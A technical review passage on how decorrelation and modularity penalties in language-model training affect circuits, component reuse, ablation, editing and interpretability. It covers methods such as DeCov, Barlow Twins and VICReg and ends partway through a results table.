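# Modularity and decorrelation pressures in language model training: effects on circuits, performance, editing and interpretability

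## Circuits, reuse and correlation in language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until the predictions are good, but the usual training objective does not specify how the network should be organised internally. In practice, the same internal parts end up serving many purposes, which keeps the network compact but makes it hard to understand and hard to change one thing without affecting others. Modularity and decorrelation pressures are additions to training that discourage this reuse. Some penalise units whose activity rises and falls together, while others penalise connections between groups of neurons, or overlap between the specialised sub-networks that some large models contain.

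*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a "royalty" feature that the model uses in contexts about both kings and queens. Editing the feature to change what the model does with kings also changes what it does with queens.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Leaving out some details of scaling and position, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one token at one layer as a sum:

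h(new) = h(old) + a + f

Here h is the running vector, a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and f is the contribution of its feed-forward layer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Since every part only adds to it, a part in layer 3 can write something that a part in layer 20 reads directly.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For the current token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, takes a weighted average of what those positions hold, and adds the result to the stream. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each number between the two matrices is the value of one unit, often called a neuron, for that token.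 A unit's input side is the pattern in the stream that makes it fire, and its output side is the vector it then adds to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities.

A feature is a property of the input that these activations encode. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats features as directions in the space of activations. One of its examples is royalty, which draws on older work on word vectors where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In the simplest case, a transformer would represent royalty with a single unit. That unit would activate near words such as "throne" and raise the scores of both "king" and "queen", while another feature would determine which of the two fits.

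### What a circuit is and how ablation finds one

A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour of the model. Many studies treat whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the parts, and "component" below means one of these. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose the name "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, with the fragment "D" followed by the fragment "urs". One head records at "urs" that "D" came just before it. When "D" appears again, a second head finds that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next fragment.

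Researchers find circuits by changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its output. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer, and store the activations from both runs. In ablation, they repeat the clean run but replace one component's activation with zero, its average value, or its value from the corrupted prompt. If the right answer becomes less probable, the behaviour needed that component. They can also restore a single clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests how far that component suffices to bring the behaviour back.

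The result of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Zero can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, in which case the damage partly reflects the unfamiliar input. An average can cause the same problem. Rai and colleagues repeat an example of a component whose normal values lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a value the component never takes. Ablating hundreds of thousands of units one by one is also slow, so large studies use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the gradients of the output.

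Testing the royalty unit would mean fixing it at its average value and checking whether "king" becomes less likely in sentences about a throne. If "queen" also becomes less likely in sentences where it is the expected word, the two behaviours share this unit.

### Reuse, redundancy, superposition and modularity

Four properties of networks can all make a circuit look tangled, and discussions often run them together.

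Reuse means that one component serves several computations. The royalty unit that feeds both "king" and "queen" is a case of it.

Redundancy means that several components compute nearly the same thing. A model might have a dozen interchangeable royalty units, for example. Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that 70–90% of the attention heads in BERT, an early transformer, could be removed with little loss, a result that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes as part of a consistent pattern. Redundancy makes ablation misleading, because removing one copy changes little while the others still work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, in which eight attention heads were already known to be backups for three others. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, with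 a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score rose to 0.94 when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), however, argues that some apparent self-repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model rather than from backup. Certain heads counteract the main heads, and when the main heads are ablated, this opposition weakens and the answer seems to recover.

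Superposition means storing more features than there are units, by giving the features overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together. Superposition produces polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A monosemantic unit responds to one concept. Monosemanticity varies separately from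 reuse, since a royalty unit that served only "king" and "queen" would be both monosemantic and heavily reused.

Modularity is the division of a network into parts that interact little. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) also requires the components for one function to lie near one another. Other researchers measure modularity from the weights alone, for instance by the share of squared weight that falls inside groups of neurons. Modularity limits sharing between groups but still allows it within them. A model could keep titles and persons in one group of units and arithmetic in another, with few links between the groups, and the royalty unit in the first group would still serve both words.

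These distinctions affect how one interprets an ablation. If removing a unit hurts performance on two tasks, one can't tell from the damage alone whether the tasks share a computation or the unit holds two unrelated features in superposition.

### How much ordinary models share

The best-known demonstration of reuse, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), compared two tasks in a small model, GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model must complete a sentence in which Matthew and Robert are at school and Robert gives a ring to someone; the correct answer is "Matthew". In the other, it must name the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. The sentences have little in common, but both tasks involve picking one item from the context and copying it. The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, or 78%.

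Overlap alone doesn't show that the shared heads do the same work in both tasks, so the researchers tested this too. The name task relies on four heads that steer copying away from wrong candidates, but these heads contributed nothing useful on the colour task. When the researchers forced them to attend to the wrong colours, to match their role in the name circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% with no new errors. However, in GPT-2 small, a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

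Any two circuits could overlap simply because some components are necessary for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, designed their measurements to address this objection. They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, ranging from addition to school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they extracted a circuit made up of the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that also appears in the circuits of at least half of the other examples of the same task. Specificity is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed. They scored the parts with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and ran the full analysis on both components and single units.

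| Measure | Method | Heads and feed-forward layers | Single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency within a task (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points of accuracy) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

At the level of components, a model uses much the same parts for every example of a task, and much the same parts for other tasks. Removing the addition circuit hurts science questions about as much as removing the science circuit does. At the level of units, by contrast, the parts matter to their own task, but few of them recur from one example to the next. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers, although feed-forward layers make up only about 4% of that model's components. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of units, so two tasks can use the same layer without using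 any of the same units. Much of the component overlap probably reflects general-purpose components and coarse measurement more than a shared algorithm of the kind Merullo and colleagues found.

The unit-level figures also need caution. The two scoring methods agree poorly. Their circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23 at the component level (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. Also, different examples may rely on the same mechanism even when the parts found for them differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were. In the largest model, two extractions on the same kind of input overlapped by just 0.385. Yet connections found for only one frequency of word helped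 the other frequencies 81–97% as much, and in all but the smallest model a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When a network is redundant, several sets of connections work nearly equally well, and a search method returns a different one each time. The study concerned connections between components, so using this to explain some of the 4% figure for units is a guess, though it seems a reasonable one.

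Studies of attention heads alone fall in between. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of a task's key heads stay the same whether the prompt gives an instruction or examples, while unrelated tasks often use other heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) finds limited overlap among the top heads and units for six instruction-following tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines the heads behind a model's tendency to repeat material from its prompt. Searches on different relations return different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly include a core that works across relations.

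Larger models also develop considerable separation without being trained for it. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tasks through six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and compared the top 0.1% of units for each task. The tasks fell into four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Two tasks shared 12.9% of these units on average if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Disabling one task's top units lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad split between language and the rest. The proposed explanation is that separation reduces interference. A model that must parse a sentence and reason about motives at the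 same time needs representations that do not interfere with each other, and a training update that improves one skill does less harm to another if the two use different units. Ordinary training therefore already produces partial separation, which is the baseline for any added pressure toward modularity.

A shared component need not play one fixed role. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models identical facts about which points in a small graph connect, and changed only the question. They perturbed the same attention head under both questions and measured the response in later heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, asking about a direct link instead of a two-step path more than doubled the head's influence on one later head (from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in their standardised measure) and reversed the sign of its influence on another.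 In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, editing an early activation made the same heads respond to a different fact, although the written prompt stayed the same. Context mattered much more in Gemma, where knowing it reduced the error in predicting a later head's response by 53.6%, than in Qwen, where the reduction was only 5.0%.

### What sharing saves and what it costs

Sharing a unit across contexts requires fewer weights than using a separate unit for each. In a model whose residual stream is 768 numbers wide, a feed-forward unit needs 768 weights to read from the stream and 768 to write to it, or 1,536 in all. One royalty unit that serves twenty kinds of context therefore uses 1,536 weights, while twenty separate units would use 30,720. The shared unit also learns from all twenty kinds of context instead of just one, and sharing may help a model handle combinations that were not in its training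 data.

Reuse, redundancy and superposition make a model harder to interpret. A label such as "royalty" describes what makes a unit fire, but if many later parts of the model use the unit's output, and use it differently from task to task, a reader can't tell from the label what the unit is doing in a given sentence. Redundancy adds near-copies to track down, and superposition can make the label wrong.

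Li and Subramani point out that changing a fact by rewriting particular weight matrices may disturb other behaviours that depend on the same matrices. Pochinkov and colleagues saw this kind of spillover in Mistral 7B when they removed units tied to biomedical papers until the model's accuracy on that text had fallen by about 20%. Its score on professional medicine questions dropped to 65% of the original, while its score on professional law stayed at 98%. That is a good result if the aim is to remove medical knowledge, but it suggests that an edit meant to change one fact in one paper could also damage related knowledge. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared the circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large and found far more overlap than among random sets of the same size. It suggests that editors could save work by starting from a circuit they already have, although the same overlap means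 that each edit could affect many other facts.

Oskin links sharing to correlation by observing that a building block which serves many computations is active whenever any of them is. Suppose that units are either on or off, and that king contexts and queen contexts each make up 1% of a text and never coincide. A royalty unit that fires in both has a correlation of about 0.70 with a unit that fires only for kings. A penalty on correlated units therefore affects shared building blocks, even though its formula contains no term for sharing. The penalty is not specific to sharing, however. It penalizes redundant copies even more, because they correlate almost perfectly, and it also penalizes units for separate concepts that merely tend to appear together, such as "doctor" and "hospital".

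Ordinary training optimizes for prediction, which indirectly determines how much a model's circuits share components and how much they stay separate. If training also discourages sharing, how does that change the circuits and what people can do with them?

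## How a decorrelation penalty works

The most direct way to discourage sharing is to measure how strongly units fire together and add that measurement to the training loss. Oskin did this in a 125-million-parameter language model, using a formula built from three standard statistics.

### From activations to a penalty

Training processes text in batches. Suppose a batch holds N tokens and a layer has C units, and write v_i(t) for the activation of unit i at token t. Each unit then has a list of N numbers, with a mean μ_i and a variance var_i, the average squared distance from that mean. The covariance of two units is

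cov_ij = average over t of (v_i(t) − μ_i)(v_j(t) − μ_j)

A token adds to the covariance between two units when both activations are above their means or both are below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other is below.

Covariance depends on scale. A network can often halve a unit's activations, double the weights that read them, and compute exactly what it did before, yet every covariance involving that unit falls by half. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes this loophole and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

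R_ij = cov_ij / √(var_i × var_j)

The penalty squares each correlation, averages over all pairs of different units, and multiplies by a strength λ:

penalty = λ × average of R_ij² over all pairs with i ≠ j

Training then minimises the sum of this term and the usual prediction loss. Because the correlations are squared, negative ones add as much to the penalty as positive ones, and one strong correlation adds more than many weak ones. A single pair at 0.8 adds 0.64 to the sum of squares, while eight pairs at 0.1 add 0.08 in total. The average squared correlation can't exceed 1, so the penalty adds at most λ to the loss. In a model with a perplexity of 20, the prediction loss is about 3, so with a λ of 0.03 the penalty makes up at most 1% of the total.

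### A worked example

Take eight tokens and three units that are either on (1) or off (0).

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| royalty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| king | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Royalty" has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25, and "king" has mean 0.25 and variance 0.1875. They fire together on two of the eight tokens, so their covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Dividing by √(0.25 × 0.1875) gives a correlation of 0.58, and "royalty" and "queen" have the same correlation by symmetry. "King" and "queen" never fire together, so their covariance is 0 − 0.25 × 0.25 = −0.0625 and their correlation is −0.33. The squared correlations are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.11, which average 0.26. Without the "royalty" unit, only the "king" and "queen" pair remains, and the penalty before multiplying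 by λ falls from 0.26 to 0.11.

The penalty therefore also applies to mutually exclusive units. Correlation measures whether two units fire together more or less often than chance predicts. Two unrelated units that each fire on a quarter of tokens would fire together on one token in sixteen. "King" and "queen" never fire together, so when one fires, the other must be off. The penalty is lowest when units fire together exactly as often as chance predicts, although Oskin describes it as forbidding them to fire together. The difference hardly matters for rare concepts. In the earlier case, where king and queen contexts each made up 1% of a text, the squared correlation between "king" and "queen" is only 0.0001. Nearly all of the penalty comes from their correlations with the shared "royalty" unit, so it is 0.33 with that unit and almost zero without it.

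Comparing units two at a time can understate redundancy that is spread across many units. In *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) consider a set of independent units and an extra unit equal to their scaled sum. With 100 independent units, the extra unit has a correlation of just 0.1 with each of them, although together they determine it completely. The squared correlation averages 0.0002 over all 5,050 pairs. A building block active alongside a hundred otherwise unrelated units therefore adds no more to the sum of squared correlations than a single pair of exact duplicates.

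### What the gradient does, and what it costs

During training, what matters is how the penalty changes when an activation changes slightly. Let z_i(t) be the activation of unit i at token t in standardised form, meaning its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. For a single pair, the gradient of R_ij² with respect to v_i(t) is proportional to

R_ij × (z_j(t) − R_ij × z_i(t))

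When two units are positively correlated, this quantity is positive at tokens where unit j is more active than unit i's activity would predict, and training lowers unit i there. Where unit j is less active than predicted, training raises unit i. Consider "royalty" and "king" without "queen". On tokens 1 and 2, where both fire, the bracket is 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15, so the penalty lowers "royalty". On tokens 3 and 4, where only "royalty" fires, the bracket is −1.15, so the penalty raises it. The two units become less correlated as "royalty" gradually stops firing in the contexts it shares with "king".

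Adding "queen" back creates an equal and opposite push on "royalty", which cancels the push from "king" exactly. The shared unit therefore receives no push from the penalty, even though it accounts for most of it. This balance is unstable, because any variation in "royalty" unrelated to both kings and queens would lower both correlations, and exact cancellation would be rare in a layer with thousands of units. Still, a large penalty doesn't guarantee a strong push to break up the unit that causes it. The penalty also pushes "king" to become a noisier detector. Its activation on tokens 3 and 4 is already zero, so it can lower the penalty only by firing faintly on tokens 5 to 8, which have nothing to do with royalty. The prediction loss has to counteract this push.

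A layer of 3,072 units, a common size in a model with a 768-wide stream, has about 4.7 million pairs. One matrix product of the standardised activations with themselves gives all the correlations at once, in roughly N × C² multiplications for N tokens and C units. That is 9.4 million multiplications per token, twice what the layer's own two weight matrices require in a forward pass, unless the correlations are computed on a sample of the tokens. Oskin describes this as a small amount of computation, and it avoids the matrix decompositions that some related methods need. Shigeto, Shimbo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decorrelated Representations Efficiently Using Fast Fourier Transform*, replace the full calculation with a looser one that grows as C log C per example instead of C², and report comparable accuracy. The penalty adds no parameters and is used only in training, so the finished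 model runs at its normal speed.

### Uncorrelated, orthogonal, isotropic, independent

Four properties go by similar names, and a penalty that secures one of them may leave the others open.

Orthogonal weights do not always produce uncorrelated activations. Two units have orthogonal weights when they read perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but whether their activations are correlated also depends on the text being processed. If the inputs to a linear layer W have covariance matrix Σ, its outputs have covariance WΣWᵀ. Orthogonal weights therefore give uncorrelated outputs when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but not necessarily otherwise. For example, one unit may read "doctor" and another "hospital" along perpendicular directions, and the two will still fire together because texts mention doctors and hospitals together. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*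 (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) relies on the link between weights and activations to justify a decorrelation penalty for preference tuning, but derives it for a linear model with independent inputs. A transformer's feed-forward layer is not linear, and its inputs are not independent.

A representation is isotropic when it varies equally in every direction, which requires both zero correlation and equal variances. Suppose two uncorrelated units have variances 4 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, each with variance 2.5, whose correlation has magnitude 0.6. If both variances had been 1, the rotated units would also have been uncorrelated. An isotropic representation stays isotropic under any rotation, even one that mixes the concepts of royalty and arithmetic, so isotropy alone can't determine which set of units is meaningful. Something else in the network, such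 as its nonlinear functions or a limit on the values a unit can take, has to tie concepts to particular units.

Independence is the strongest of the four. If units are independent, knowing the values of some doesn't help predict the rest, whereas zero correlation rules out only linear relationships. For example, if one unit takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a second unit is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. Zero correlation does imply independence for a pair of units that only take the values 0 and 1, and many of Oskin's units come close to this on-or-off behaviour. But a group of units can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. If two units fire independently, each on a random half of the tokens, and a third fires whenever exactly one of them does, the penalty is zero because every pair is independent, yet any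 two of the units determine the third.

Zollikofer and colleagues tried to remove this leftover dependence from image models. They trained a second network to predict half of the units from the other half, while the main network learned to make the prediction fail. Reducing the dependence did not improve performance on later tasks.

The effect of such a loss also depends on which activations it can reach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that predicts a set of known concepts and, separately, a representation of everything else, with an independence loss between the two. The loss became unstable late in pretraining, as the model came to depend on its predicted concepts. In the next stage of training, the same loss would not have affected the residual, which is what neither prediction captures, because the design blocks gradients along that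 path. The developers replaced it with two terms, each at half the original weight. One keeps the predicted representation of everything else independent of the known concepts, and the other does the same for the residual.

### DeCov, Barlow Twins and VICReg

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode redundant input into statistically independent components. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a training objective, under which no unit in a layer should be predictable from the others.

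Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) brought the decorrelation penalty to ordinary supervised training in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*. They had noticed that two things that reduce overfitting, more training data and dropout (randomly switching units off during training), also lower the covariance between hidden units. Their penalty, DeCov, lowers this covariance directly. It is half the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of different units. It leaves out the variances because there is no reason to want those small.

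One test of DeCov used images of two handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but in the test images the digits were unrelated. A network that had learned to use one digit as a clue to the other would do worse at test time. Accuracy on the right digit was 96.75% with no regulariser, 97.39% with dropout and 97.99% with DeCov. The experiment suits the method unusually well because the correlation between features was an accident of the training data, whereas most correlations in text, like the one between doctors and hospitals, also hold outside it.

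Because DeCov uses covariance, it affects shared units differently from Oskin's version. In the eight-token example, its gradient lowers the shared "royalty" unit's activation on the four tokens where it fires and raises it on the other four. This pushes the unit toward a constant, whereas Oskin's correlation penalty doesn't change it.

*Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) trains a network on images without labels. It makes two distorted copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and passes both through the network. It then correlates every output unit on the first copy with every output unit on the second. One term of the loss pushes each unit's correlation with itself toward 1, so that the output ignores the distortion. The other pushes all remaining correlations toward 0, so that units don't duplicate one another. After a shortened training run, a simple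 classifier using the network's features recognised 71.4% of ImageNet images. It recognised 57.3% when the network was trained with only the first term, and 0.1%, which is chance among 1,000 classes, with only the decorrelation term. A decorrelation penalty therefore needs another loss term to determine which information is worth keeping, and in a language model the prediction loss does this.

VICReg, from Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, splits the job into three terms. An invariance term makes the outputs for two views of an image similar, and a covariance term works much like DeCov. The new part is a variance term, which charges any unit whose standard deviation over the batch falls below a target:

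variance term = average over units of max(0, 1 − standard deviation)

Both methods reach 73.2% on ImageNet after full training. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) builds on VICReg's terms.

Both methods apply their loss to the output of an extra network and discard that network after training. *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) explains why this helps. Two variables are independent if they stay uncorrelated under a rich enough set of nonlinear transformations. Decorrelating the outputs of a wide network with random weights therefore makes the units at its input pairwise independent. If the extra network is linear, those units become only uncorrelated. The proof covers random weights, and the evidence for trained weights is experimental. Oskin penalizes the units directly, without an extra network,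 so this result doesn't apply.

### How units escape by going constant

A unit that never changes has zero covariance with every other unit, so, as Cogswell and colleagues point out, setting all of a layer's incoming weights to zero minimizes DeCov. Only the main training objective prevents this. VICReg's invariance term adds to the problem, because it is also minimized when every image produces the same output. When Bardes and colleagues removed the variance term, the network collapsed to identical outputs, with or without the covariance term. Training briefly with the invariance and variance terms gave 57.5% accuracy, and adding the covariance term raised it to 68.6%.

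Using correlation removes the reward for shrinking, but constant units are still a problem. A constant unit's correlation with any other unit is zero divided by zero, which implementations usually avoid by adding a small number to the denominator. This makes the correlation zero, so a constant unit counts as perfectly decorrelated. Bardes and colleagues note that the outputs of Barlow Twins, before the method rescales them, can shrink until they are constant to numerical precision.

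Oskin ran into a collapse with a different cause. Each feed-forward unit in that model combines two detectors, which the paper calls operands, with values between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B ("A and B") and the other A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Such a unit is easiest to read when its operands are clearly on or clearly off, so training included a crispness penalty, the average of v(1 − v) over all tokens. It is largest at v = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For an operand with mean μ and variance var,

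E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²]

The variance is E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] = var + μ², and therefore

E[v(1 − v)] = μ − μ² − var = μ(1 − μ) − var

An operand that is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest has μ = 0.5 and var = 0.25, so its penalty is zero. An operand stuck at 0 also has a penalty of zero, so a perfect detector and a dead one score the same. Before operands reach these values, the penalty can be lower for the one that is nearly dead. For example, an operand that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 has a penalty of 0.09, while one fixed at 0.05 has a penalty of about 0.05. If an operand is below one half on every token, the penalty pushes it down on every token. As it nears 0, the sigmoid function that keeps it in range flattens out, leaving almost no gradient to bring it back.

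Oskin counts an operand as selective if more than half its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. With the crispness penalty alone, only 2% of feed-forward operands were selective, and most of the others were constants. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from its wider context, was worse, at 240 compared with 153 for the same model without a penalty on those operands. Penalizing the feed-forward operands also lowered the selective share in the attention layers from 27% to 20%.

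The repair is a variance floor, which charges each operand whose variance over the batch falls short of the threshold:

floor = λ × average over operands of max(0, 1 − var / 0.003)

| | Crispness penalty alone | With variance floor |
|---|---|---|
| Selective feed-forward operands | 2% | 25% |
| Selective attention operands | 20% | 45% |
| Perplexity on held-out text | 23.2 | 20.1 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 240 | 144 |

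Putting the floor on either kind of layer produced most of the recovery in prediction, but the selective share rose mainly in the layers that had the floor. All these figures come from single training runs.

The design has two weak points. First, the floor pushes a clean detector for anything rarer than about 3 tokens in 1,000 to fire more often, because its variance is below the threshold. Many words and concepts are that rare. A detector that fires on 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, which is high enough to avoid this pressure. Second, the floor uses the variance itself, where VICReg uses the standard deviation. Bardes and colleagues call using the standard deviation crucial, because the gradient of the variance approaches zero as a unit's output approaches a constant. This probably makes dead operands harder to revive, a difficulty Oskin attributes to the flat ends of the sigmoid.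 Oskin advises applying the floor from the first training step, so that it prevents operands from dying instead of having to revive them.

Other pressures can have the same effect. *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) reports that attention units collapsed when their output had to decode directly into vocabulary words, because they could easily lower the loss by outputting a constant that reproduced overall word frequencies. A penalty on total activity also killed units that compute "A and B", which already fire rarely.

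Decorrelation did not contribute to the crispness collapse, because the models that collapsed had no decorrelation penalty. Oskin added the penalty later, to a version in which each unit also learns how much to blend its logical operation with an ordinary activation function. In that version, 78% of feed-forward operands were selective before Oskin added the penalty.

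## How decorrelation changes a model's circuits

In the main experiment on sharing, Oskin took the model in which 78% of feed-forward operands were selective, trained it again at five strengths of the decorrelation penalty, from 0.001 to 1, and compared the wiring of all six models. As the penalty grew, fewer units read each concept and each unit drew on more inputs, while the models predicted text about equally well. It is less clear whether the penalty broke up shared parts, because removing duplicate units would produce much of the same change.

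### How the model works

All six models have 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Each trained for one epoch on the same collection of web text. Oskin ran each setting once, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the results vary between random seeds.

In a conventional model of this design, the nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers is GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), Oskin replaced the GELU units with pairs of operands. Each operand is a weighted sum of the stream x, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by a sigmoid function σ:

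A = σ(w_a · x)

B = σ(w_b · x)

Each pair produces two outputs, "A and B" and "A and not B". Each output scales its own vector, which the layer adds to the stream. If A detects royalty and B detects men, the first output can raise the score of "king" and the second that of "queen". An ordinary layer can approximate "A and not B", but here a single output expresses it directly. A pair has two sets of input weights and two output vectors, so 1,536 pairs use as many parameters as 3,072 ordinary units.

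The attention heads use the same design. A head normally moves a list of unrestricted numbers from one position to another. Oskin uses half of that list for A values and half for B values, and the head moves their products instead. The head's attention weights are computed as usual. In both kinds of layer, the design restricts what a unit detects but not what it can write to the residual stream.

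Training tended to diverge when purely logical units made up more than about half of a feed-forward layer. Oskin therefore let each unit blend its logical output with an ordinary GELU, using a learned weight α, and penalized reliance on the GELU part. The average α reached 0.81, and no unit's α fell below about 0.2. Weighted by the size of the units' outputs, the logical part accounted for 87% of the computation.

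### The circuits before decorrelation

A selective operand gives a clear signal that changes with the input, but a person may still be unable to name what it detects. Oskin could directly decode what the feed-forward units wrote into a recognisable category of words for only 38.7% of them. The figure rose to 65.3% with a tuned lens, a learned translation from each layer's internal coordinates into those of the output. For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", for example, the lens decodes one unit in layer 5 as "opposite", several layers before "worst" becomes the model's top prediction. In attention, 50% of operands were selective, with far more in the last six layers (78%) than in the first six (18%).

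Many of these units were redundant. Switching off any single "A and B" unit barely changed the prediction loss, but switching off all of them raised it by 0.65, a large increase for a model whose loss is about 3. This could be because the layer holds many copies of each detector, or because it spreads each concept over many units that all respond differently.

To tell these apart, Oskin removed the combined output of a layer's "A and B" units and then restored only its strongest directions. In the first layer, four directions recovered 95% of the lost performance. That layer computed only a handful of things, each with about 180 units, and a single unit could represent its whole group. In layers 9 and 10, recovery took about 256 directions. Each concept there involved 15 to 40 units, and the best single unit correlated with it at only 0.4 to 0.7.

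The number of units a concept was spread over also depended on the kind of concept. Even in layer 10, one unit detected newlines perfectly, and single units detected digits and punctuation about as well as the whole layer could. But a concept marking clause and sentence boundaries was spread over 21 units, none of which reproduced it alone.

In every layer, most of these units rose and fell together, with one pattern of activity accounting for 74–90% of their variance. Yet in layer 10, restoring this pattern alone recovered just 3.7% of the lost performance, so it had little to do with prediction.

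### Counting readers and inputs

Fan-out is the number of later units that read a concept. Oskin represents a concept as a direction in the residual stream and counts a unit as reading the concept if the input weights of the unit's operands align with that direction.

Fan-in is the number of separate inputs needed to reconstruct what a unit reads. The calculation starts from a dictionary of candidate inputs, called atoms, which includes tokens carried up from the input, concepts from earlier layers and directions that attention supplies. A standard procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the atom that best accounts for what the unit fires on. It then picks the atom that best accounts for the remainder, readjusts the weights on all the atoms chosen so far, and repeats until the reconstruction is good enough. Oskin does not state how closely a reader's weights must align with a concept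 or how good a reconstruction must be. Both counts depend on those thresholds, so changes in the counts between models are more informative than their absolute sizes.

The fan-in and fan-out figures can't be counts of the same connections from opposite ends, though Oskin calls them "the two faces of one change". If they were, total fan-in would equal total fan-out, and average fan-in divided by average fan-out would equal the number of concepts divided by the number of readers. With the numbers of concepts and readers fixed, the two averages could only rise or fall together. In the experiment they moved in opposite directions, and their ratio rose a hundredfold. This is probably because they count different things. Fan-out is calculated from weights and covers only concepts, while fan-in is calculated from activity and also includes tokens and attention.

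### Results at six penalty strengths

The log-ratio in the table is the base-10 logarithm of fan-in divided by fan-out. It is negative when concepts have more readers than units have inputs, and positive when they have fewer.

| Penalty strength λ | Average size of correlation | Fan-out (readers) | Fan-in (atoms) | Log-ratio | Selective operands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 20.8 | 2.2 | −0.98 | 78.7% |
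| 0.001 | 0.11 | 7.6 | 1.2 | −0.79 | 71.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.09 | 7.7 | 1.2 | −0.81 | 70.3% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.1 | +0.10 | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 9.4 | +0.54 | 51.6% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 1.4 | 14.9 | +1.02 | 62.2% |

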